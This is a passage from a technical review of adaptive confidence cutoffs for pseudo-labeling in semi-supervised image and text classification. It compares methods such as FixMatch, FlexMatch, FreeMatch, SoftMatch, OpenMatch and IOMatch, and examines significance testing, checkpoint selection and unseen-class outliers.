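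Adaptive cutoffs have little room to reduce error on CIFAR-10. A network trained on all 50,000 labels has an error of 4.62%, and FixMatch comes within a quarter of a percentage point of that with 250 labels. With 4,000 labels, all four methods have lower error than the fully labeled network, probably because Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained that network with only weak augmentation.

CIFAR-100 leaves more room for improvement, since training with every label gives 19.30% error. But with 10,000 labels, the adaptive rules improve on FixMatch by at most half a percentage point. ReMixMatch, an older method without a confidence cutoff, beats all four with 20.02% error. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its use of mixup and an extra task that needs no labels.

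Better pseudo-labels during training do not always lead to a better final model. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, Chen and colleagues found that SoftMatch used more pseudo-labels than FixMatch and FlexMatch throughout training, and that a larger share of them were correct. Its advantage in test error was greatest in the first 50,000 steps, and the final results barely differed. So when labels are plentiful, an adaptive rule mostly saves training time.

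An adaptive cutoff can also make the choice of τ less critical. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, lowering τ from 0.95 to 0.75 doubled FixMatch's error, while FlexMatch's rose only from 4.97% to 6.08%. At 0.50, FlexMatch also did poorly, with an error of 14.16%.

The size of the gain also depends on the rest of the method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added FlexMatch's class-wise cutoffs to three methods:

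| Method | CIFAR-10, 40 labels | CIFAR-100, 400 labels | STL-10, 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 74.61% → 73.74% | 87.45% → 85.72% | 74.68% → 73.42% |
| UDA | 10.62% → 5.44% | 46.39% → 45.17% | 37.42% → 29.53% |
| FixMatch | 7.47% → 4.97% | 46.42% → 39.94% | 35.97% → 29.15% |

Plain pseudo-labeling, which doesn't train on strongly augmented images, gained almost nothing from adaptive cutoffs. UDA and FixMatch started from nearly the same error on CIFAR-100, but FixMatch gained five times as much as UDA. The two methods differ in their targets and in the cutoff τ, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't explain why FixMatch gained more.

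### ImageNet, where training had not finished

ImageNet looks like an exception, with a gain of three points at 100 labels per class. But Wang and colleagues write that the models only start to converge at the end of the million steps, so part of the gain may come from faster convergence rather than higher final accuracy.

Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on ImageNet with larger batches than TorchSSL used, and for 300 passes through the unlabeled images instead of roughly 100. Their error was 28.54% with 10% of the labels, about 128,000. With 400,000 labels, the TorchSSL version of FixMatch had an error of 32.28% and SoftMatch had 29.49%, so the original FixMatch did better than both with about a third as many labels.

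FlexMatch also slows training on ImageNet, though hardly at all on small datasets. It looks up and updates a record for every unlabeled image, which raises the time per step from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and adds more than two days over a million steps. FreeMatch needs no such record and runs as fast as FixMatch.

### What three runs can show

Wang and colleagues needed about two days on one V100 GPU for a run on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and about ten for a run on CIFAR-100 or STL-10. Three runs of a single method across the twelve settings in their main comparison therefore take about 190 days on one such GPU. Researchers settle for three runs because of this computing time, though three is a small number when results vary widely.

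Sohn and colleagues' five runs on the same 40 CIFAR-10 labels had errors of 5.46%, 6.17%, 9.37%, 10.85% and 13.32%. Averaging only three of these runs could give an error as low as 7.00% or as high as 11.18%, a difference larger than FlexMatch's gain over FixMatch on that task.

The spread is also uncertain. If errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.28 across three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.15 to 1.8. A small ± in the table is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

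A rough test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

standard error = √(s₁²/3 + s₂²/3)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. With three runs each, a difference must exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, or about 4.3 if one standard deviation is much larger than the other.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
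| CIFAR-100, 400: FlexMatch over FixMatch | 6.48 | 1.05 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 400: SoftMatch over FlexMatch | 2.84 | 1.04 | 2.7 |
| STL-10, 40: FlexMatch over FixMatch | 6.82 | 3.39 | 2.0 |
| STL-10, 40: FreeMatch over FlexMatch | 13.59 | 2.42 | 5.6 |
| STL-10, 40: FreeMatch over SoftMatch | 5.86 | 2.03 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 10: FreeMatch over FlexMatch | 5.78 | 7.37 | 0.8 |

FlexMatch's gain on CIFAR-100 and FreeMatch's on STL-10 clearly pass this test. The other gains might be real, but these runs can't establish that. They include the one in the last row, which Wang and colleagues present as one of FreeMatch's main results. With one label per class, FreeMatch's error was 8.07 ± 4.24% and FlexMatch's was 13.85 ± 12.04%. If matching runs used the same labeled images, comparing the methods run by run could detect smaller differences, but the papers give only averages.

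Wang and colleagues ran their own significance test, the Friedman test, which compares the rankings of several methods across datasets. With seven methods and four datasets, the statistic was 3.56, above the 2.66 needed for significance at the 5% level. The seven methods are therefore probably not all equally good, but the test doesn't show that FreeMatch is better than any particular one of the others.

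Averages over many settings can mislead too. FreeMatch's mean error over the twelve settings is 11.26%, compared with 14.40% for FlexMatch. About 93% of that 3.14-point difference comes from five settings: STL-10 with 40 labels, CIFAR-10 with 10 labels, and the three SVHN settings. Over the other seven, the average difference is 0.4 points, and about three-quarters of that comes from CIFAR-100 with 400 labels.

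### The choice of checkpoint and the choice of code

The main TorchSSL results use the checkpoint with the lowest test error in each run, out of about a thousand saved at 1,000-step intervals. Choosing the checkpoint this way makes every method look better than it would in use.

The median over the last 20 checkpoints gives an idea of how much. Sohn and colleagues reported the same measure, so the results can be compared with theirs. The first column gives their results with RandAugment, the strong augmentation that TorchSSL uses.

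| Dataset and labels | FixMatch, original code, last 20 | FixMatch, TorchSSL, last 20 | FixMatch, TorchSSL, best | FlexMatch, TorchSSL, last 20 | FlexMatch, TorchSSL, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 13.81% | 7.99% | 7.47% | 5.19% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.26% | 4.46% | 4.21% | 4.47% | 4.19% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 28.29% | 29.19% | 28.03% | 28.11% | 26.49% |
| STL-10, 250 | – | 12.34% | 9.81% | 9.27% | 8.23% |
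| STL-10, 1,000 | 7.98% | 7.38% | 6.25% | 6.15% | 5.77% |

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, choosing the best checkpoint lowers the error by about a quarter of a point, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the four methods. Choosing the best checkpoint narrows FlexMatch's lead on STL-10 with 250 labels, from 3.1 points over the last 20 checkpoints to 1.6, but widens it on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, from 1.1 to 1.5.

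The code makes a larger difference when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FixMatch's error was 13.81% in the original code, or 11.39% with CTAugment, and 7.99% in TorchSSL by the same measure. The choice of checkpoint accounts for only half a point of the gap between 13.81% and 7.47%. The rest must come from the code, the labeled images or chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added several techniques to stabilize training, which may be why their runs vary less.

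Comparing FlexMatch's 4.97% error with the error reported in the FixMatch paper would suggest that adaptive cutoffs reduce error by six to nine percentage points. When both methods run in the same codebase, the reduction is 2.5 points. Sohn and colleagues warn that results for the same technique can't always be compared directly across implementations, because details such as the optimizer and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) matter. In their tests, changing the weight decay by a factor of ten could raise the error by ten points or more when labels were scarce.

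On STL-10 with 1,000 labels, the choice of strong augmentation mattered more than the cutoff. Sohn and colleagues' FixMatch had an error of 5.17% with CTAugment and 7.98% with RandAugment. The CTAugment error is lower than that of any adaptive method in TorchSSL, even though it was measured at the last checkpoints and the TorchSSL errors at the best ones.

### Class balance as a rival explanation

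Distribution alignment, like adaptive cutoffs, can stop a model from neglecting some classes, but it leaves the cutoff at 0.95. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, it lowered the error of Sohn and colleagues' FixMatch by 9.8 points, to 40.14%. In the same setting in TorchSSL, FlexMatch improved on FixMatch by 6.5 points, FreeMatch by 8.4 and SoftMatch by 9.3. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, alignment lowered the error by 1.9 points and FlexMatch by 2.5.

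If alignment lowered the error of TorchSSL's FixMatch by the same 9.8 points, the error would be 36.6%, lower than that of any of the three adaptive methods. But gains seldom transfer exactly between codebases, and none of the three papers reports a run of FixMatch with alignment in TorchSSL. The benchmark also suits alignment, because every class is equally common in both the labeled and unlabeled images.

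FreeMatch and SoftMatch also each add a balancing step (the fairness term and uniform alignment, respectively), which makes it harder to tell how much of their gain comes from the cutoffs. Removing uniform alignment raised SoftMatch's error only slightly in Chen and colleagues' ablation, and the fairness term made little difference to FreeMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. But FreeMatch's largest gain is on STL-10 with 40 labels, where Wang and colleagues don't separate the effect of the cutoffs from that of the fairness term.

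Their experiments with unbalanced data come closer to a direct test. They compared three methods with and without ABC, an auxiliary classifier designed to compensate for class imbalance. These are the error rates on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class is many times the size of the smallest:

| Dataset, largest / smallest class | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | FixMatch + ABC | FlexMatch + ABC | FreeMatch + ABC |
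|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 18.5% | 17.8% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 150 | 31.2% | 29.5% | 28.8% | 22.3% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 49.1% | 48.9% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 46.2% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 62.5% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 58.9% | 58.9% |

In every row, adding ABC to FixMatch helps more than switching to an adaptive cutoff. With ABC added to both, FreeMatch's advantage over FixMatch nearly disappears on CIFAR-10 but remains at about one point on the milder version of CIFAR-100. Much of the benefit of adaptive cutoffs on unbalanced data therefore seems to come from balancing the classes, which other tools do more effectively.

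SoftMatch does better than FreeMatch on the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with an error of 27.4%, although the two results come from separate experiments. Chen and colleagues attribute much of its success on such data to uniform alignment, which pushes the predictions toward equal class frequencies. This worked better than aligning them to the true frequencies. One likely reason is that the CIFAR test sets contain the same number of images of every class, so a push toward the rare classes improves the score. The result may not hold where classes that are rare in training are also rare in use.

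### Starting from a pretrained model

TorchSSL trains all its networks from random parameters, while its successor, USB, starts from pretrained models. Pretraining can matter far more than the cutoff rule. In the calibration experiments described earlier, FreeMatch with a pretrained network had an error of 16.18% on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, compared with 37.98% in TorchSSL. The difference was much smaller on STL-10 with 40 labels, where the error was 14.88% with pretraining and 15.56% without.

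Zhang, Mai and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 is no longer much of a test for models like DINOv2. Their linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 reached 88.1% accuracy, an error of 11.9%, compared with 19.30% for the TorchSSL network trained on every label. On several of the harder datasets they chose instead, the same procedure gave accuracies between 30% and 70%.

On those six datasets, with between 1 and 80 labels per class, labeled-only fine-tuning was about as accurate as FixMatch, FlexMatch and SoftMatch. When training updated all of the model's parameters, adding the unlabeled images sometimes even lowered accuracy. Zhang, Mai and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage what the model learned in pretraining. Updating only a small set of added parameters improved the semi-supervised methods considerably, but it also improved labeled-only training, which still matched or beat them.

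Networks trained from scratch need unlabeled images when labels are few. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, Sohn and colleagues' labeled-only network had an error of 79%, and FixMatch reduced it to 49%. A pretrained model already has most of the general visual knowledge that a network trained from scratch must learn from the unlabeled images, so it has less to gain from them but still risks learning from wrong labels.

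The comparison may be somewhat unfavorable to the semi-supervised methods. Zhang, Mai and colleagues' way of choosing settings without held-out labels doesn't always find the best values, and methods that use pseudo-labels have more settings to get wrong. These methods might also benefit from training for longer than the 35 epochs each method received. Still, someone with few labels faces the same difficulty in choosing settings, and labeled-only training is simpler.

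The ranking of the cutoff rules is also less stable with pretrained models. In the comparison from *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples* described earlier, adaptive cutoffs performed better on CIFAR-100 with one label per class but not on medical images.

Some newer work keeps the confidence cutoffs but changes what they control. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, use LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with few added parameters. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix and thin matrices of rank 4, this means training about 6,100 parameters instead of 590,000. Liu and colleagues argue that with so few trainable parameters, updates from bad pseudo-labels easily interfere with those from good ones.

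Their method, TriNoL, therefore trains three sets of LoRA matrices and uses two cutoffs to assign each unlabeled image to one of them:

1. Above the upper cutoff, the first set learns the pseudo-label as in FixMatch. It also learns from the labeled images.
2. Between the cutoffs, the second set learns to match the full list of probabilities instead of a single class.
3. Below the lower cutoff, the third set learns to give the top class a lower probability.

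With cutoffs of, say, 0.95 and 0.50, the three most confident As in the eight-item batch would go to the first set, four items to the second, and the wrong C at 0.48 to the third. The third rule excludes the predicted class, whereas the negative labels in UPS and FullMatch exclude the least likely classes. It would correctly exclude C here, but it would also exclude the right class whenever a low-confidence prediction was correct.

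Liu and colleagues limit that danger by using only the first set of matrices to classify new images. The other two sets therefore affect the final predictions only through the network's last layer, which all three share. The first set learns only from human labels and high-confidence pseudo-labels, just as it would with LoRA and a fixed cutoff.

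## When the unlabeled data contains classes the model was never taught

In most of the benchmarks so far, every unlabeled image is guaranteed to belong to one of the labeled classes, but photographs from the web have no such guarantee. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that must learn to recognize ten people using a few labeled photographs of each. If its unlabeled data are photographs of random people, almost none will show any of the ten, but the model can only answer with one of the ten names.

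### Why a cutoff can't exclude every outlier

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes it was trained on, so its confidence measures only how likely one of those classes is relative to the others, assuming that one of them is correct. A model trained only on cats and dogs might give a photograph of a fox a probability of 0.97 for dog. The photograph would then pass FixMatch's cutoff with a label that cannot be correct. Good calibration on the labeled images doesn't prevent this, because they include no foxes.

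Suppose that 300 of 1,000 unlabeled images belong to unseen classes. Researchers call these images outliers.

| Cutoff | Known-class images kept | Outliers kept | Minimum share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60%, or 420 | 20%, or 60 | 12.5% |
| Looser | 90%, or 630 | 60%, or 180 | 22.2% |
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |

The last column assumes that the model labels every known-class image correctly. If it correctly labels 95% of those that pass the strict cutoff, quality is 83%. Lowering a cutoff never removes outliers, and in this example it adds 120 of them along with 210 known-class images, so more than a third of the added labels are wrong.

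Outliers also distort the statistics behind adaptive cutoffs. FlexMatch lowers all its cutoffs while many images have never had a confident prediction, so the fewer outliers the model is confident about, the lower the cutoffs that outliers have to pass. For example, suppose CIFAR-10 is split into six known and four unseen classes of 5,000 images each. The model is confident about every known-class image and half of the outliers, and its predictions for those outliers are spread evenly over the known classes. Each known class then has a count of about 6,667, but 10,000 images have never had a confident prediction, so β is 0.67 and every cutoff is 0.475 instead of 0.95. If the model were confident about none of the outliers, the cutoffs would be 0.14, too low to reject anything.

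FreeMatch uses the average confidence as its global cutoff. If known-class images average 0.90 and outliers 0.60, the 300 outliers lower the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.81. In SoftMatch, the outliers lower the mean in the same way and also increase the variance. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.10, the weight of a label with a confidence of 0.60 rises from 0.01 to 0.47. With the variance divided by four, as published, the weight rises from almost zero to 0.05.

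Oliver and colleagues provided early evidence that outliers do harm. They trained models to recognize the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class. They always drew the unlabeled images from four classes but varied how many of those four were among the six. When enough of the four were outside the six, adding the unlabeled images could give worse results than using none. They did not retune the methods' settings for this experiment and note that doing so might narrow the gap.

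### OpenMatch: a separate outlier detector

*OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) adds an outlier detector to FixMatch. For each known class c, the detector has a yes-or-no classifier that estimates the probability d(c) that an image belongs to that class. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low.

For a labeled image, the detector's loss is

−log d(true class) + the largest value of −log(1 − d(c)) among the other classes c

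The second term trains only the classifier that comes closest to wrongly accepting the image. On unlabeled images, two more terms encourage definite answers and similar answers for two random crops of the same image. After ten epochs, the method starts selecting images:

1. The main classifier predicts a class for each unlabeled image.
2. If d for that class is below 0.5, OpenMatch treats the image as an outlier.
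3. FixMatch trains on the remaining images, with its usual confidence cutoff.

OpenMatch repeats the selection every epoch. If the classifier labels a fox image as a dog with 0.97 confidence but the dog detector gives it a score of 0.20, OpenMatch leaves the image out.

Saito and colleagues compared error rates on known classes, with 100 labels per class on CIFAR and 10% of the labels on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet:

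| Dataset, known / unseen classes | Labeled images only | FixMatch | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 30.5% | 29.8% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 34.7% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 20.9% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

FixMatch gained almost nothing from the unlabeled images on CIFAR, but a lot on ImageNet-30. To explain the difference, Saito and colleagues measured how often a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random known-class image, where 50% is chance. A model trained only on labeled images scored 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on ImageNet-30. FixMatch lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 60.4% and raised the ImageNet-30 score to 88.6%. A confidence cutoff may therefore be enough when the model can already tell most outliers from known-class images. OpenMatch scored 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.4% on ImageNet-30.

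These results also relied on extra labels. For CIFAR, Saito and colleagues tuned the settings on a validation set with 50 labeled images per known class, half as many as they used for training.

### IOMatch: a "none of these" target

Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *IOMatch*, argue that a detector trained on very few labels rejects many known-class images, which then have little chance of returning to training. (They are a different team from the one behind the theory of FixMatch.) IOMatch keeps the yes-or-no classifiers but combines them with the main classifier's probabilities p(c) to form a target with one extra class:

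target(c) = p(c) · d(c), for each known class c

target(none of these) = Σ p(c) · (1 − d(c))

| Image | p (cat, dog) | d (cat, dog) | Target (cat, dog, none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.03, 0.97 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.003, 0.194, 0.803 |
| Unclear dog | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.12, 0.63, 0.25 |

A second classifier, which includes the extra class, learns to predict the whole target from the strongly augmented image if the target's largest value exceeds 0.5. It therefore trains on both images, treating the fox mostly as "none of these". The main classifier uses an image only if its own confidence exceeds 0.95 and the "none" value is below 0.5, so it skips both. The two classifiers share most of the network, so even images that the main classifier skips can improve the features it uses. This target can rule out all the known classes at once, whereas a negative label rules out individual classes.

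Li and colleagues compared the methods in one codebase, running each method three times and using the best epoch of each run. The table shows accuracy on known classes.

| Dataset, known / unseen classes | Labels per class | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 4 | 81.6% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 43.6% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 92.9% | 86.4% | 92.3% | 66.3% | 93.9% |
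| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 4 | 46.3% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 37.5% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 / 80 | 25 | 66.5% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 62.7% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 4 | 48.9% | 44.1% | 50.3% | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 / 50 | 25 | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.6% | 66.5% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 4 | 43.1% | 43.4% | 47.3% | 28.5% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 25 | 64.4% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 61.2% | 64.8% |

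With four labels per class, FlexMatch and FreeMatch clearly beat FixMatch when all the classes are known. When the unlabeled data contains unseen classes, both do worse than FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and on the 100-class dataset with 80 classes unseen, though some of the gaps are within the variation between runs. When only 20 of the 100 classes are unseen, FreeMatch leads again. The distorted counts and averages would explain this pattern, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

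OpenMatch was worse than FixMatch in every row of the table, and Li and colleagues conclude that "a bad detector is worse than no detector at all". One test also included outliers and counted "none of these" as a seventh class. On that test, OpenMatch's average accuracy per class on CIFAR-10 with four labels was 14.4%. A model that rejected every image would score one-seventh, or 14.3%.

They also ran the methods with and without outliers on 50 classes of CIFAR-100:

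| Method | 4 labels per class, no outliers | With outliers | 25 labels per class, no outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 45.6% | 43.9% | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| OpenMatch | 39.2% | 37.6% | 67.8% | 66.5% |
| IOMatch | 55.9% | 56.1% | 73.3% | 69.8% |

OpenMatch was less accurate than FixMatch even when the unlabeled data contained no outliers, which supports the argument about bad detectors. But with four labels per class, IOMatch led FixMatch by ten points without outliers, so most of its advantage at that label count has little to do with unseen classes. Some of it may come from distribution alignment, which IOMatch uses on CIFAR-100 and FixMatch does not. Li and colleagues left alignment out on CIFAR-10, where it could lower accuracy, possibly because outliers distort the average prediction it depends on.

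The two papers also report conflicting results for FixMatch. On the same split of CIFAR-10, Saito and colleagues measured an error of 29.8% with 100 labels per class, while Li and colleagues measured about 7% with only 25 labels per class. The training settings differed, and reporting the best epoch hides any later decline.

### How harmful are unseen classes?

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, argue that earlier tests exaggerated the harm. Those tests kept the size of the unlabeled set constant, so adding outliers meant removing known-class images, and either change could lower accuracy. This objection applies to the downward trend in Oliver and colleagues' experiment, but it less easily explains why accuracy fell below that of a model trained without unlabeled data, because losing useful images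 should only remove their benefit.

He and colleagues kept the known-class images and added outliers in steps. On CIFAR-10 they treated five classes as known and used 100 labels, and on CIFAR-100 they used 1,000 labels. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no outliers | 20% of outliers | All outliers | CIFAR-100, no outliers | All outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
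| Labeled images only | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 67.7% | 66.8% | 65.4% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 36.5% | 44.1% | 17.6% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 71.7% | 63.8% | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 72.3% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 35.4% |
| SoftMatch | 76.4% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 45.5% | 40.8% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.6% | 47.3% | 36.7% | 29.2% |

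They conclude that unseen classes do not necessarily reduce accuracy and can raise it. But their main results suggest that these classes lower accuracy for FixMatch and its successors. The most robust methods in their comparison, such as Interpolation Consistency Training, stayed within half a point of the labeled-only model on CIFAR-10 with or without outliers. These methods were robust largely because the unlabeled data hardly affected them.

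The improvements come mainly from FixMatch, in tests that added 20% of the outliers from a single source. Its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 71.0% with trucks and to about 70% with handwritten digits, but fell to 50.4% with frogs. FlexMatch dropped from 77.0% to about 61% with the same digits, so even images that look nothing like the known classes can reduce accuracy. FixMatch's gains are hard to interpret because it was slightly less accurate than labeled-only training before He and colleagues added any outliers. That is unusual for FixMatch and suggests a problem with the implementation or settings.

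Bae, Kim and Do (2025), in *CaliMatch*, found less damage. They averaged five runs with outliers making up 30% or 60% of the unlabeled data. These are the accuracies at 60%:

| Dataset | Labeled images only | FixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch | CaliMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.8% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 68.6% |
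| TinyImageNet | 39.7% | 42.9% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 44.7% |

FixMatch still beat labeled-only training on every dataset, and the older outlier methods improved on it by less than 1.5 points. An earlier study, *Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition* (Roy and Etemad, 2023), also found that unlabeled data helped. It compared 11 methods, including on unlabeled faces from another source whose expressions might not match the known classes. ReMixMatch, which has no confidence cutoff, did best on those faces, while FixMatch did best when the labeled and unlabeled data matched.

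The controlled comparisons suggest that outliers usually make cutoff methods less accurate, by two to four points in Li and colleagues' FixMatch runs and by about 25 in He and colleagues'. Whether the unlabeled data are still worth using depends on the task and the implementation, so it is essential to compare the results with training on the labeled data alone.

Adaptive cutoffs made their largest gain over FixMatch on STL-10, even though its unlabeled images include outliers. A lower cutoff admits more known-class images as well as more outliers, and with four labels per class, the benefit of the known-class images may outweigh the harm from the outliers. The published comparisons don't include STL-10 without its outliers, so they don't measure how much the outliers reduce accuracy.

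### Calibrating the classifier and the detector

CaliMatch addresses overconfidence in both parts of OpenMatch. It groups labeled validation images by confidence, measures the accuracy of each group, and trains the model toward those accuracies instead of toward certainty. An unlabeled image must then pass two cutoffs:

Σ p(c) · d(c) > 0.5 and largest p(c) > 0.95

The first sum is 1 minus IOMatch's "none" value. On CIFAR-100 with 60% outliers, calibration cut the classifier's calibration error from 0.256 to 0.025 and raised accuracy from 65.7% to 68.6%. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed (from 0.696 to 0.687), so the accuracy gain probably came more from better pseudo-labels for known classes than from detecting more outliers. Calibrating only the classifier also helped accuracy more than calibrating only the detector on all four datasets.

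### Other uses for outliers

Some methods try to learn from outliers without deciding which images they are. *Fix-A-Step* (2022) uses unlabeled images to create more varied versions of the labeled ones, and ignores the unlabeled loss whenever its update conflicts with the labeled loss's update. In He and colleagues' tests, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 66.2% to 50.9% as they added outliers.

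If the classes form a hierarchy, an outlier can have a correct label at a higher level. A model that knows several beetle species could label an unfamiliar one "beetle". In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) train on such labels and add a mechanism to limit overconfidence. They report matching a fully supervised model with 20 labels per class on iNaturalist19, a collection of nature photographs.

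Open-world methods also sort the outliers into new classes. *SECOS* (2026) criticizes the usual way of scoring these methods, which matches the model's groups to the true classes after the fact, using the match that gives the highest accuracy. This requires a labeled test set containing the new classes, which a real user wouldn't have.

Open-set methods reject outliers or give them a class of their own. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) reports that these methods, from OpenMatch to CaliMatch, assume balanced classes and perform poorly when class sizes in the unlabeled data are unequal.

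## Pseudo-label cutoffs for text classifiers built on pretrained language models

Researchers have applied the same cutoff rules to text classifiers that, for example, sort news articles by topic or tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier usually starts from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which learned by predicting hidden words in a large collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on labeled examples of the task.

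The starting classifier is therefore much better than in most of the image experiments. In *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Text Classification with Few Labels*, Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 30 labels per class and reached an average accuracy of 80.85% across five datasets before using any pseudo-labels.

But fine-tuning can also make a model confident very quickly. A large pretrained network can fit a few dozen labeled texts in a few passes. If its confidence on the unlabeled texts rises just as fast, most of them exceed a cutoff of 0.95 almost from the start, and FixMatch loses the slow curriculum it gets on images.

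### Back-translation in place of image distortion

Text also has no agreed equivalent of strong image augmentation. Rotating a photo of a cat doesn't change its label, but changing one word can turn a good review into a bad one. The usual substitute is back-translation, which Xie and colleagues used in UDA. A translation system converts the text into another language and back, so "the plot is hardly original" might return as "the story is not very original". The model assigns a pseudo-label to the original text and learns to predict it from the new version.

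Back-translation needs a trained translation system, which Mukherjee and Awadallah count as an outside resource. They also point out that the system's errors often turn the result into a paraphrase. These errors can also change the meaning so that the pseudo-label no longer fits the text.

Back-translation also provides less variety than image augmentation. Chen and colleagues translated their texts through German and Russian before training SoftMatch, so the model saw the same stored versions repeatedly, whereas an image gets a new random distortion each time. Li and colleagues' theory of FixMatch requires augmentation to hide the feature that the model relies on. A paraphrase may be too mild to do this, because an article about a football match, for example, still mentions football after translation.

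### SoftMatch and USB on text

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for about 262,000 steps, with 16 labeled and 16 unlabeled texts per batch. They kept each method's settings from the image experiments, so FixMatch presumably used a cutoff of 0.95. With 40 labels, each labeled text appeared in training about 105,000 times, always unaltered. Each unlabeled news article appeared only about 40 times, compared with roughly 9,400 for a CIFAR image, so a text that failed the cutoff had far fewer later chances to pass it.

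The table gives error rates over three runs. AG News has four news topics, and the Amazon and Yelp datasets contain reviews with one to five stars.

| Dataset and labels | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 40 | 16.83 ± 1.68% | 17.10 ± 3.13% | 15.49 ± 1.97% | 12.68 ± 0.23% |
| AG News, 200 | 14.34 ± 1.90% | 11.24 ± 1.43% | 10.95 ± 0.56% | 10.41 ± 0.13% |
| Amazon, 1,000 | 50.29 ± 4.60% | 42.70 ± 0.53% | 42.34 ± 0.62% | 42.14 ± 0.92% |
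| Yelp, 1,000 | 47.49 ± 6.83% | 39.56 ± 0.70% | 39.01 ± 0.17% | 39.31 ± 0.45% |

As with images, the choice of rule matters most when labels are scarce. SoftMatch's lead over FixMatch on AG News shrinks from 4.4 points with 40 labels to 0.8 with 200, and on Yelp the two differ by a quarter of a point. SoftMatch also beats FlexMatch by 2.81 points on AG News with 40 labels, but that lead is uncertain. It is about 2.5 standard errors, and with only three runs and such unequal spreads, significance at the 5% level requires about 4.3. Chen and colleagues tracked the quantity and quality of pseudo-labels only on images, so it is unclear whether SoftMatch gained by using more texts or by giving wrong labels less weight.

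These experiments used the USB codebase. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares 14 semi-supervised methods on images, audio and five text datasets, with 10 to 200 labels per class for text. It leaves out DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia topics, because the best methods already did about as well on it as training with every label.

For text, USB selects the best checkpoint on validation data instead of test data. This removes one flaw of the TorchSSL comparisons but creates another, because the AG News validation set has 10,000 labeled articles, far more than the 40 or 200 used for training.

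Wang and colleagues found that unlabeled data did not consistently improve performance across their tasks, especially when labels were scarce. Comparing cutoff rules only with each other can miss this, because all of them may do worse than training on the labeled data alone. Chen and colleagues' text results include no labeled-only model, so readers can compare the rules but can't tell whether any of them improved on labeled-only training.

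### Choosing texts by repeated predictions

Mukherjee and Awadallah avoid both back-translation and a confidence cutoff. Their method, uncertainty-aware self-training, measures how much the model's predictions vary under dropout, as UPS does for images. It works in rounds:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the labeled texts.
2. Draw 16,384 unlabeled texts and classify each one 30 times with dropout switched on.
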